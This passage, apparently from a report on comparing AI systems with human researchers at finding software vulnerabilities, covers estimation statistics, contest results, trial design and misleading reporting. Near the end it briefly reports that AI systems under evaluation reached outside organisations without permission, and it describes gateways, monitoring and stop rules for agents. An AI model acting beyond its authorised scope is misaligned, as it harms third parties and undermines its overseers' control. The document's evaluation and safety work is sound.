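where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. This formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. A common correction gives

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = (31 × 41 ÷ 13) − 1 ≈ 97

Together the two groups found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 40 of the estimated 100 remain. Recall is 30% for the AI systems and 40% for the humans. The ratio between the two would be the same for any total, so capture-recapture can't change which group is ahead, but it does indicate how many flaws both groups missed.

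The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 16, so a rough 95% range for the total is 65 to 129, which leaves 7 to 71 flaws unfound. The estimate also depends on the judges' rules for grouping reports. If they matched 15 pairs of findings instead of 12, the simple formula would give 80, and if they matched 10 it would give 120.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts the method needs: defects only the first inspector found, defects only the second found, and defects both found. Here they are 18, 28 and 12. A bug bounty rarely yields a reliable third count, because the owner repairs a flaw after the first report. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way round this, in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unrepaired while a second team searches the same code. According to the paper, the result applies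 only to code that isn't changing, since developers may add flaws faster than anyone removes them.

### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

The calculation assumes that the humans are equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the AI systems found it. In each row below, the site really has 100 flaws, the AI systems find 30 and the humans find 40. The rows differ only in the kinds of flaw each group finds.

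| Situation | Expected overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Each group is equally good at every kind of flaw | 12 | 100 |
| Both groups find easy flaws more often | 16 | 75 |
| Each group specialises in different flaws | 8 | 150 |

For the second row, suppose half of the flaws are easy. The AI systems find 50% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, while the humans find 60% and 20%. The two groups have 15 easy flaws in common but only 1 hard one. The large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is, since most of the hard flaws remain undiscovered.

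For the third row, suppose half of the flaws are cross-site scripting and half are abuses of business rules. The AI systems find 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the humans find 20% and 60%. They now share only 8 findings, and the formula estimates that both groups missed 88 flaws when the true number is 38.

Both errors are plausible. Most of the professionals in the Stanford study found the same two flaws, which suggests they favoured easy ones, while XBOW's 2025 record suggests specialisation. The errors can also cancel out, so an estimate that looks sensible isn't evidence that the assumptions hold.

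One remedy is to sort the flaws by type and estimate each type separately. In the example with easy and hard flaws, this gives 25 × 30 ÷ 15 = 50 easy flaws and 5 × 10 ÷ 1 = 50 hard ones, which is correct. But the estimate for hard flaws depends on a single shared finding. If the groups had happened to share two, it would have been 25.

A third group of searchers can also reveal a problem with an estimate. If comparing two human teams' findings gives an estimate of 75 flaws, but comparing either team's findings with the AI systems' gives 150, the human teams probably share preferences that the AI systems don't, which would make 75 too low. But 150 could still be too high.

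### Measuring each side against everything anyone found

An organiser who doesn't want to estimate the unknown flaws can use pooled recall, which is the share of all known flaws that each side found. In the ticket-shop example, the pool holds 58 flaws, so the AI systems have a pooled recall of 30 ÷ 58 = 52% and the humans 40 ÷ 58 = 69%.

Calculating these percentages requires no assumptions about independence, but they change with every new entrant. If another AI system finds 50 flaws, 20 of them already in the pool, the pool grows to 88. The original AI systems' share falls to 34% and the humans' to 45%, although neither group found any fewer flaws. The pool can't be larger than the true total, so an entrant's pooled recall is always at least as high as its real recall.

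Mozilla's Firefox browser shows how far pooled recall can fall when a later search finds more flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. If the pool contained only these findings, Opus 4.6's pooled recall would have dropped from 100% to 22 ÷ 293, or about 8%. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the models, because they searched different versions with different amounts of effort, and Mythos Preview couldn't find flaws Mozilla had already fixed.

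Fixing the list of flaws in advance keeps the percentages stable. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed flaws. PentesterLab reports that combining a model's three runs substantially raised its coverage in most cases. A score on such a list is still pooled recall, because the list contains only flaws that somebody had found and disclosed.

### Planted flaws and the AI Cyber Challenge

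An organiser can measure recall by adding flaws to the target and counting how many each entrant finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. Systems from seven teams searched open-source projects for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results for planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analysed the contest's records in *SoK* and counted the real flaws that the systems had also found.

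| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 63 | Unknown |
| Found by at least one team | 54 (86%) | 25 |
| Repaired by at least one team | 43 (68%) | 12 |

DARPA's original announcement gave a lower count of real flaws, 18, with 11 patches. DARPA also first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which would have made the detection rate 77%, and then corrected it to 63. Its page describes 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found.

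The 86% is the combined result of seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities, at most 44% of the planted flaws. The rules prohibited human interaction during the final, and no human researchers competed, so there is no human recall to compare with either figure. The models date from 2025, and later ones might do considerably better.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

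The planted flaws must have been much easier to find than the real ones. If the systems had found 86% of the real flaws, as they did of the planted ones, their 25 real findings would imply a total of about 29 (25 ÷ 0.86), leaving only four unfound in 54 million lines of code. In curl alone, which was one of the projects in the final, maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Some of those are probably in newer code or of types that the contest didn't test, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

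Zhang, Park and colleagues provide a likely reason. They tested the planted flaws with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. Without a language model, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google-backed service that fuzzes open-source software, and added others to the service where necessary. A natural flaw that fuzzing could find in six hours would probably have been found and repaired long ago, so the natural flaws that remain are mostly ones that fuzzing missed.

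The organisers also made some flaws easy on purpose, to test whether the systems could repair them or recognise duplicates. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag event. For 30 of the 63 flaws, the systems could limit their search to a recent set of changes, and the largest set was 1,407 lines long.

Some planted flaws may have been harder to find than natural ones. No system found the two flaws planted in curl that required a long chain of encoding or encryption steps to trigger, and few accidental flaws require that. Some misses had little to do with a system's ability to find flaws. Two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang, Park and colleagues suggest that reliably combining fuzzing with a simple repair agent could have put a system in the top three.

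An organiser could instead put back real flaws that developers had already repaired, as BountyBench did. These flaws arose naturally, but a model's training data may describe them. For that reason, the organisers of the DARPA contest wrote most of their flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration. Somebody also had to find the repaired flaws before they could be fixed, so they still don't represent the flaws that everyone missed.

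Planted flaws are more useful for comparing entrants than for estimating how many flaws everyone missed. If AI systems find 80% of them and people find 50%, that is good evidence that AI systems are better at finding flaws of that kind, provided neither group is unusually good at spotting artificial code. The organiser should plant flaws only in a copy of the system, since adding them to a live ticket shop would put its customers at risk.

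### Finding flaws that people missed for years

News of an AI system finding a very old flaw often comes with the claim that AI is now better than people at this work. The strongest case for this is Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also describes bugs from the wider project, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Researchers had studied the browser for all that time, and Mozilla had fixed only 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025.

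Whoever searches second can find only the flaws that the first searcher missed. Suppose a browser has 1,000 flaws, and people find 700 of them over the years. Developers repair those, and an AI system that also finds 70% of flaws then finds 210 of the remaining 300. A journalist could truthfully report that AI had found 210 flaws that people had missed for years. But if the AI system had searched first, people would have found 210 flaws that it had missed. Even a weaker system that found only 40% of the remaining flaws would have found 120 that people had missed.

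Earlier searchers' reports can also lead developers to remove a whole class of flaws. Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier around the process that displays a website, by tampering with objects that other code relies on. Mozilla changed the design to block this kind of attack. Its logs show that the AI system later tried the same approach many times and failed. A count of the flaws that AI found afterwards leaves out those researchers' contribution.

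A flaw's age is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A flaw can survive for 20 years because it is hard to see or because nobody looked closely at that part of the code. Mozilla says it hasn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and that finding such bugs takes a small number of experts a lot of time. It also says it has found no type or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. These are Mozilla's judgements, not trial results, but they suggest that the AI system's main advantage was the amount of code it could examine.

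That advantage still matters to Mozilla. The search found 271 security flaws in a heavily tested browser, which is evidence that the existing combination of people and fuzzing had missed a great many, but not that people with the same time and budget would have found fewer. Mozilla's engineers also built the scaffold around the model, helped choose which files it searched and triaged the results.

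Mozilla usually assigns a high severity rating based on how the browser crashes, without building a working attack. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair, but a single high-severity flaw is rarely enough to take over the browser, so the 180 high-severity flaws shouldn't be counted as 180 ways to break into someone's computer.

### What people find after the AI has finished

Testing the claim that AI is better requires the reverse test, in which an AI system searches until it stops finding flaws, developers repair everything it reported, and people then search the repaired software. If skilled people found almost nothing in a reasonable time, that would be much stronger evidence for it than a list of old bugs.

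Nobody has published quite this test for Firefox. The closest figures are for April 2026, when Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs:

| Source of the report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same scaffold | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

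The three figures of 37 are approximate, because Mozilla says only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. About 78 bugs, or 18%, came from outsiders or from methods other than the AI scaffold. Other searches were therefore productive too, but this doesn't show that people found bugs the AI had missed. Some reports may have arrived before Mythos Preview reached the same code, and some outsiders may have used AI themselves. Mozilla doesn't say how many hours anyone spent. It says it hasn't yet found all the latent bugs in Firefox.

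A proper reverse test also needs a control group. Suppose people find 40 flaws in an untouched copy of the ticket shop, while an equally skilled group with the same hours finds 28 in a copy where developers have fixed the flaws the AI system found. The AI system would then have found about 30% of the flaws that people find. Two sealed searches of the same copy give the same information with less work, as in the earlier example where people found 40 flaws, 28 of them new.

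The sequential version is still worth running, because people may search differently when the easy flaws are gone. If they don't have to report those, they might have time to find 35 flaws instead of 28. An owner deciding whether to hire people after an AI scan needs the count from the sequential version.

### Agents that use the same model but find different flaws

A small overlap between the flaws found by people and those found by AI systems does not necessarily show that the two have different abilities. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which two groups of agents with the same model also found largely different flaws.

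In the experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and the agents could share ideas and tools on a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned section of the projects' core code.

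| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Text processed | Flaws the other group didn't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 266 | 27 million tokens | 254 |
| Separately assigned | 21 | 6.5 million tokens | 9 |

The separately assigned agents found 21 flaws, so the overlap between the two groups could not have exceeded 21. The coordinated group also found 12 of those flaws, more than half, so the separately assigned agents added only nine to its total. Anthropic nevertheless calls the methods largely complementary, and PentesterLab agrees that there was surprisingly little overlap.

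About half of the coordinated group's findings were outside the core code that the other agents were told to search. Within that code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw, so the difference between 266 and 21 comes mostly from the coordinated group's larger budget and greater freedom to choose targets.

If all 21 of the separate agents' findings were in the core code, along with about 133 of the coordinated group's, and both found 12 of the same flaws, capture-recapture gives a total of 133 × 21 ÷ 12, or about 230 flaws there. The coordinated group would have found 57% of them. The true total is probably higher, because agents built on one model tend to make the same choices and may also overlook the same flaws. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name.

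The rate of discovery also suggests that the coordinated agents had found no more than half of the flaws. If they had found more, they should have been finding new ones more slowly by the end, but their pace stayed roughly constant. They may have kept it up by moving to code that they hadn't searched, so it doesn't prove that the core code held many more flaws.

The experiment had no human entrants, and an AI agent judged the findings, so it can't show whether people would have found the same flaws. It shows that instructions and budget can produce a small overlap in findings even when the underlying model is the same. People and AI systems need the same freedom to choose where they search before an organiser can attribute a small overlap in their findings to different skills.

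## Designing a fair trial

An organiser can compare people and AI systems in four main ways. One uses records that platforms already hold, and the other three require someone to set the conditions in advance.

| Design | What it can establish | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of platform records | How results differ between kinds of report, or change after a new rule | Access to data, analysts' time | Entrants choose their targets, and some don't disclose AI use |
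| Parallel trial | Which side finds more in the same period under the same rules | Entrants' fees, triage, owners' cooperation | Few targets, so a wide margin of error |
| Crossover | Which side finds more when both have searched every target | Two search periods, with a reset between them | Knowledge and repairs carry over |
| Randomised trial of people with and without AI | How much AI helps people | Many participants, supervision of the group without AI | It doesn't test AI systems working alone |

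### Learning from platform records

Records are readily available and cover years of real reports, but differences between targets can easily distort comparisons. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports sent to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found signs of AI involvement in 3,000. It rated 51% of these as highly complete, compared with 34% of the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap shrank to 9 points when reports were compared only within the same project and quarter. About half of the apparent advantage therefore came from which projects people used AI on and when.

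After the same adjustment, the valid share of reports that maintainers had decided on was only 0.4 percentage points lower for AI-involved reports. Among all reports, including undecided ones, the share confirmed as valid was 11 percentage points lower for bugs that AI had discovered itself. But maintainers hadn't reached a verdict on 62% of those, and they didn't reject significantly more of them. Reporters who used AI without saying so were also in the comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Most of the reports concerned ordinary bugs, so the results may not hold for bug bounties.

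Records become more informative when a programme changes one rule on a known date. Wang and colleagues studied Google's reward increase of July 2024 using 18 months of data from before it and six months from July onwards. They first compared the average number of flaws researchers found each month, which rose by 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3. In the two Google programmes that kept their old rates, the number rose by 11%, so general growth could explain part of the increase but probably not most of it.

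An average can also rise because of a trend that began before the change. To check this, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the months before the increase and another to the months after:

flaws per month = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT

T is the number of months since the change, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the jump in July 2024, and β₂ is the change in slope. For all flaws, the estimated jump was 10 a month, but the 95% interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump. For flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, the estimated jump was 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028).

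Wang and colleagues also calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage rise in flaws divided by the percentage rise in the average reward. It was 37 ÷ 177, or about 0.2, so doubling the reward would be associated with roughly 20% more flaws. For the most sensitive systems, the elasticity was 7.2, but the interval ran from 2.2 to 32.4 because researchers found so few flaws in those systems.

The data stop in December 2024, partly to keep the spread of AI tools in 2025 from affecting the results. Someone studying AI could apply the same method to later events, such as the new rules listed in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for mass submission after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. GitHub began to require a working demonstration in May. Immunefi, a platform for blockchain software, limited new accounts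 to one report a day until their first paid report, and the Node.js programme blocked newcomers who had no Signal score.

These events are harder to interpret than Google's. Programmes tend to tighten their rules when reports are unusually bad, so reports would probably improve somewhat even without the new rules. The rules also change who takes part. In Oyama and colleagues' economic model, a higher cost of participating reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9 under one set of assumptions. Those numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. A larger share of a programme's reports could be valid even if researchers found fewer flaws in total.

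To study AI entrants in this way, analysts would need platforms to record:

- the kind of entrant behind each report, with the model and scaffold version
- every report and its outcome, including duplicates and rejections
- every search, including those that found nothing, with its target, hours and spending
- the dates of invitations, software releases and changes to scope or rewards

Searches are the hardest to record, because platforms normally see only reports. If Tern doubled its spending and made twice as many findings, its AI system would appear from the platform's data to have improved. A platform could ask entrants to send their test traffic through a gateway that logs the time and target, but it would still depend on entrants for spending figures. It should also pay entrants the same whatever they declare about their use of AI, as Wordfence does.

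### Three kinds of trial

In a parallel trial, AI systems and people search during the same period. Both sides can search the same targets, with sealed submissions and full credit for every finder, or the organiser can randomly assign each target to one side. The closest precedent is the 2025 ARTEMIS study by Lin and colleagues.

Parallel tests from 2026 mostly compare AI systems with each other. Carettoni (2026), in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, tested products from Aikido and XBOW side by side and checked every finding by hand. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of agents that search security firmware, offers a useful procedure. No run had access to another run's results, and reviewers didn't know which model or configuration had produced a finding. However, while one reviewer labelled all 138 sampled findings for the main target, a second labelled only 56 of them.

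Even a large number of findings is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports 407 findings, some of them critical, from an exercise with AI models, but it doesn't show how many findings human researchers would have made in the same time.

In a crossover, entrants swap targets halfway through. Tern might search shop A while Mira searches shop B, then each would take the other's shop. If A has more flaws, both benefit from it once. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan a related trial in which 60 developers repair flaws with and without a language model:

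| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alone | With AI | Alone | With AI |
| B | With AI | Alone | With AI | Alone |

Every developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. In a pilot with eight students, 8 of 16 repairs made with AI passed all the security tests, compared with 7 of 16 made without it, a difference too small to be evidence either way.

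The main danger in a crossover is that something from the first period affects the second. Biolo and colleagues chose four tasks that need different kinds of repair, so that solving one wouldn't help with the next. AI systems can also benefit from changes to the target or files left over from earlier runs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), 398 of 400 runs reused data that a scanning tool had stored during an earlier run. The reuse saved only an estimated 5 to 30 seconds per run, but a stored list of flaws would matter far more.

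In a crossover trial, the organiser has to reset both the target and the entrant's machine between periods. Nobody can reset a live shop with real customers, and its owner would have to leave the flaws found by the first entrant unrepaired until the second had finished, so crossover trials are better suited to copies of live systems.

Randomly assigning who may use AI avoids the problem at NeuroGrid, where teams chose for themselves whether to use it. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to 2025 models and asked everyone to carry out three prepared attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices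 and 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the effects on completing an entire attack were generally not statistically significant.

Those results were out of date within months. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, and it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models had improved, and Claude Code could also run commands itself, unlike the chatbots the participants had used. The trial is still good evidence of how little 2025 chatbots helped people with limited skills, but not of what agents or expert users can do now.

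### A trial with 40 programmes

Suppose a group of programme owners wants to know whether to hire Tern or an experienced researcher for a week. They agree to compare how many valid findings each makes in five days, on a budget of $4,000, in a web application that neither has tested before. Tern's entry includes the staff who check its reports, and the researchers may use any tools they like, including AI. These rules match the choice the owners face, and nobody has to stop the researchers from using AI.

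Forty owners agree to take part. They may have better security than owners who refuse, so the result will apply most directly to programmes like theirs.

The organiser gives each of the 40 sites to only one side, so the owner can repair a flaw as soon as it is reported without depriving the other side of a finding. Having both sides search every site would remove differences in difficulty, but owners would have to leave flaws open until both had finished, and Tern's traffic might trigger a firewall that also blocked the researcher.

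Before drawing lots, the organiser sorts the sites into strata:

| | Public source code | Private source code |
|---|---|---|
| Programme under two years old | 8 sites, 4 for each side | 12 sites, 6 for each side |
| Older programme | 6 sites, 3 for each side | 14 sites, 7 for each side |

The trial could also stratify by type of application. Help Net Security reported that the AI teams' advantage at NeuroGrid varied about threefold between kinds of challenge. But with only 40 sites, many strata would leave too few sites in each to divide evenly.

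The organiser also draws lots to match the 20 researchers with the 20 sites reserved for them, and draws again if a researcher has already reported flaws to the programme they drew. On every site, the entrant receives two customer accounts, the same kind of documentation and the same traffic limit, but no access to private source code.

All searches start at 09:00 UTC on a Monday and stop at 09:00 on Saturday. A report counts only if it reaches the organiser before the deadline. If an entrant stops after an hour, its site stays in the results.

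Tern makes one attempt on each live site, and only those 20 attempts count towards the main result. Four owners also supply a copy of their site. Tern makes three attempts on each copy, using a fresh machine and restoring the copy before each attempt. If Tern finds 0, 2 and 5 flaws in its attempts on one copy, a single attempt on the live site is a poor guide to what it would usually find there.

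Two judges triage the reports blind, as described earlier, using a common template. Before drawing lots, the organiser publishes the primary measure, which is the number of distinct valid findings of medium severity or higher. Precision, speed and cost are secondary measures. Choosing the primary measure in advance matters because an organiser who tests ten independent measures has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one apparently significant difference when none exists. The count becomes final 90 days after the deadline, whatever the status of the remaining reports.

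The 40 live searches cost $160,000 and Tern's 12 repeat attempts add $48,000, before anyone pays for triage or supervision.

### Equal time or equal budget

To be fair, the trial needs a budget limit as well as the five-day limit. With unlimited money, Tern could run hundreds of agents at once, while a researcher can't work more than 24 hours a day. With only a budget limit, one side could spread its work over months, and the site might change during that time.

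Equal-time and equal-budget limits can favour different entrants. Participants in the RAND trial had eight hours for the harder challenges, which would cost $480 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a professional. Sperisen and colleagues' agents solved the whole set for less than $20, so an equal budget would pay for at least 24 attempts at it. An equal-time rule would give a single agent just eight hours.

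Equal time is the better basis for comparison if an owner needs answers before a big sale, and equal budget is better if money is the main constraint. A budget comparison also depends on current prices, so the organiser should publish them with the result. If model prices halve next year, the same $4,000 will buy Tern's system twice as much searching.

The 40-programme trial limits both time and spending because the owners want to hire someone for a week at a fixed price. Of Tern's $4,000 per site, $2,400 might go on models and $1,600 on 16 hours of staff time. The same $4,000 buys about 40 hours of a researcher's work. Tern's engineering costs should be listed separately.

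With each report, the organiser should record the time and the money spent so far. Readers can then compare the two sides after two days, or after $1,000, as well as at the end. They can't tell from these records what either side would have found with $8,000, and an entrant that knew it had only $1,000 might have searched differently.

### What 30 findings against 20 can show

Suppose Tern makes 30 valid findings on its 20 sites and the researchers make 20 on theirs. The ratio is 1.5. If findings occur independently of each other, each count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of separate events in a fixed period. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

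1.5 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/20)) = 0.85 to 2.64

The result is therefore compatible with Tern finding anything from 15% fewer flaws than the researchers to more than two and a half times as many. With 300 findings against 200, the ratio is the same but the interval is 1.25 to 1.79, which is good evidence that Tern finds more.

Both intervals are too narrow if the findings are clustered in a few targets. Suppose 12 of Tern's 30 findings come from one shop whose developers forgot to check permissions. Tern made 18 findings on its other 19 sites, while the researchers made 20 on their 20. If that shop had gone to a researcher in the draw, the researchers might have made more findings than Tern. The Poisson formula treats the 12 findings as independent, although they all depended on one draw.

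Resampling by target takes this into account:

1. Write each site's number of findings on a card, and keep Tern's 20 cards separate from the researchers' 20.
2. Draw 20 cards from each pile, putting each card back before the next draw, so that some sites appear twice and others not at all.
3. Add up the findings on each side and calculate the ratio.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

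In a stratified trial, the draws should stay within each stratum. If we ignore strata and assume that the researchers' findings are spread fairly evenly, the interval here is roughly 0.6 to 3.4. The ratio varies so much because the shop with 12 findings is missing from about a third of the draws and appears several times in others. With so few sites, even this interval is only a rough guide.

The larger trial's interval also widens. If its 500 findings came from 400 sites in the same pattern as before, the interval would be about 1.15 to 1.96 instead of 1.25 to 1.79. But if they came from the original 40 sites because each had ten times as many flaws, the interval would still be roughly 0.6 to 3.4. Searching more sites reduces this uncertainty, but finding more flaws in the same sites may not.

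Liu and colleagues resampled whole projects 5,000 times for this reason, but Wang and colleagues resampled individual flaws when they calculated elasticities. If a few productive researchers each reported several of those flaws, the confidence intervals for those elasticities are probably too narrow.

The owners can use the same arithmetic to decide how large a trial they need. If Tern really makes 1.5 times as many findings, they need about 200 findings in total for an 80% chance that the interval excludes 1. At 1.25 findings per site, that means 160 sites and $640,000 in search costs. If findings are as clustered as in the example, the trial needs about 360 sites. A trial with 40 programmes can therefore detect only a large difference, but it can test the procedure before anyone pays for a larger trial.

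### Permission and safety

A public bug bounty doesn't necessarily permit a trial. Some programmes ban automated tools, and a site may rely on payment or hosting companies that haven't agreed to be tested. Each system's owner should give written consent that names the AI system, the dates, the permitted addresses and the people who will see the reports. Owners must be able to withdraw at any time.

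During 2026, AI systems under evaluation reached outside organisations without permission, so an instruction to stay in scope isn't enough. The organiser should send all test traffic through a gateway that blocks every address not on the approved list. The human researchers should use the same gateway, for safety and so that the organiser can compare the two sides' behaviour.

Monitoring takes more work than it did on the university network, where Lin and colleagues could watch each agent continuously. Twenty agents running day and night for five days produce 2,400 hours of activity. The organiser will need automatic alerts as well as people on call, and each owner should have someone watching for slow pages, locked accounts or damaged data.

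The stop rule should be just as specific. Lin and colleagues classed overloading a service, permanently damaging data, locking accounts and phishing as unsafe. They could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. In the 40-programme trial, any of those unsafe actions, or any contact with an unapproved system, should end that entrant's search of the site. If two of Tern's agents break the rules for the same reason, the organiser should stop all 20 until someone has fixed the cause. The entrant keeps credit for valid findings from before the violation, but not for any that depended on it.

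The organiser should also report violations alongside the number of findings. Lin and colleagues observed none from any participant. If Tern's system had none on 20 sites, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per site, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 sites without a violation. The published figures should include attempted violations that the gateway blocked, because otherwise a strict gateway could hide a system's reckless behaviour.

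## Reporting a comparison so that others can check it

A well-run trial can still mislead people if its organiser publishes only the most flattering results. Suppose Tern's AI system searches three identical copies of the ticket shop and makes 15, 19 and 26 valid findings, an average of 20. Mira searches a fourth copy once and also makes 20. The two are level, but Tern could truthfully publish any of these headlines:

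- "AI finds 30% more flaws than expert", from its best run (26 against 20)
- "AI six times as productive", from the first day of that run (12 against 2)
- "AI finds three times as many cross-site scripting flaws", from its best category (9 against 3)

Mira could reply that she found eight business-logic flaws and the system found two. All four comparisons are accurate, but someone who saw only one of them could not tell from it that the overall result was a tie.

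### FireCompass's ranks in July 2026

Leaderboards also offer many choices of period, category and filter. FireCompass (2026) published three positions that its AI agent held on HackerOne on 17 July. The agent was third in the United States for the previous quarter. For the current quarter, which was only 17 days old, it was second for reputation from critical flaws and first among newcomers. All three ranks came from a filter for American businesses testing web applications. FireCompass calls them "point-in-time peaks", but claims in the same post that its agents "reached the world's top three".

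Percentages calculated from the agent's 150 reports from April to June can differ just as much. Programmes accepted 19 reports and closed 58 as duplicates, 49 as Informative and 6 as Not Applicable. They hadn't decided on the other 18.

| What counts as success | Reports | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The programme accepted it | 19 | 13% |
| The programme accepted it or called it a duplicate | 77 | 51% |
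| The programme didn't call it Not Applicable | 144 | 96% |

FireCompass gives the first two figures but relies on the third when it calls the agent precise, citing a Not Applicable rate of 4%. That rate leaves out the Informative reports, which were a third of the total. Among the 132 judged reports, precision was between 14% and 58%, depending on how many duplicates were real flaws.

FireCompass also says that 64% of the reports with a severity rating were high or critical. But 101 reports had a rating, and programmes had confirmed only 77 reports, either by accepting them or by marking them as duplicates. At least 24 of the ratings therefore belong to unconfirmed reports.

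### Three agents, one run each

The French bounty platform YesWeHack gave three coding agents two exercises each from the security company PortSwigger's public training material, without telling them what kind of flaw to look for. According to Clubic, OpenAI's Codex solved the first, a cross-site scripting exercise, in under four minutes and gained administrator access in the second in 1 minute 14 seconds. Claude Code got stuck on the first for nearly 20 minutes, then took 34 minutes on the second and needed a person to prove the attack. Google's Gemini CLI refused to attack at all. From the times on the second exercise, a journalist could report that Codex was about 28 times as fast as Claude Code.

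But each agent's second exercise contained a different type of flaw, and YesWeHack based its times on single sessions. In the exercise that both agents did, YesWeHack told Codex, but not Claude Code, to get administrator access, which sent Codex looking for login pages that the site didn't have. YesWeHack says that the two agents' results aren't directly comparable.

A results table should also specify how it defines success. PortSwigger's site never marked Codex's second exercise as solved, because Codex stopped once it had administrator access and didn't delete a user as the exercise required. Stopping there would be the right choice on a live site. Publishing the logs would also help readers resolve discrepancies, such as the time lost on the first exercise in YesWeHack's article on Claude Code, which is given as almost 20 minutes in one place and over half an hour in another.

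Results from live applications can be just as selective, and reporting only one finding can give the wrong impression. In October 2026, YesWeHack and the drug company Sanofi presented a trial of AI agents on five of Sanofi's web applications. Clubic's *Les hackers IA de YesWeHack ont débusqué des failles chez Sanofi* reports that within hours the agents found flaws that ordinary scanners usually miss, but people had already reported more than half of the agents' findings.

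### Doyensec's test of Aikido and XBOW

The security consultancy Doyensec published a much fuller record in May 2026. Carettoni, its co-founder, and his colleague Anthony Trummer compared AI testing products from Aikido and XBOW, which cost $4,000 per scan. They picked two open-source applications at random from a list of 442: Fider, which collects user feedback, and Photoview, which displays photo galleries. Doyensec's reviewers confirmed nearly all of the findings.

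| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Fider, true findings | 17 of 19 | 24 of 25 |
| Photoview, true findings | 32 of 32 | 7 of 7 |
| Both applications | 49 of 51 | 31 of 32 |
| Severity ratings upheld | 69% | 68% |

Aikido found 58% more flaws in total, but XBOW found more in Fider. With only two applications, the total is weak evidence of which product would do better on a third. The counts also depend on how the judges group findings. Seven of XBOW's findings in Fider shared one root cause, and counting them as one would reduce XBOW's total to 25 and raise Aikido's lead to 96%. That comparison would be unfair to XBOW, because Doyensec didn't check Aikido's findings for shared causes in the same way.

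Aikido paid for the study. Carettoni says that the company took no part in collecting or presenting the results, but it had a say in the test's constraints and could choose to publish the whole report or only cite parts of it. If XBOW had won by 49 to 31, the public might never have seen the full report. An organiser can avoid this by having the sponsor agree to full publication before the test begins.

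Readers can also use Doyensec's report to check Aikido's advertising. In *Aikido vs XBOW*, a summary on Aikido's website, Frelas presents the 58% as "58% more coverage", but coverage implies recall, which Doyensec didn't try to measure. Frelas also says the products shared only three findings and that XBOW had no access to the source code. Doyensec counted three shared findings in Fider and four more in Photoview, and its staff uploaded the source code to XBOW.

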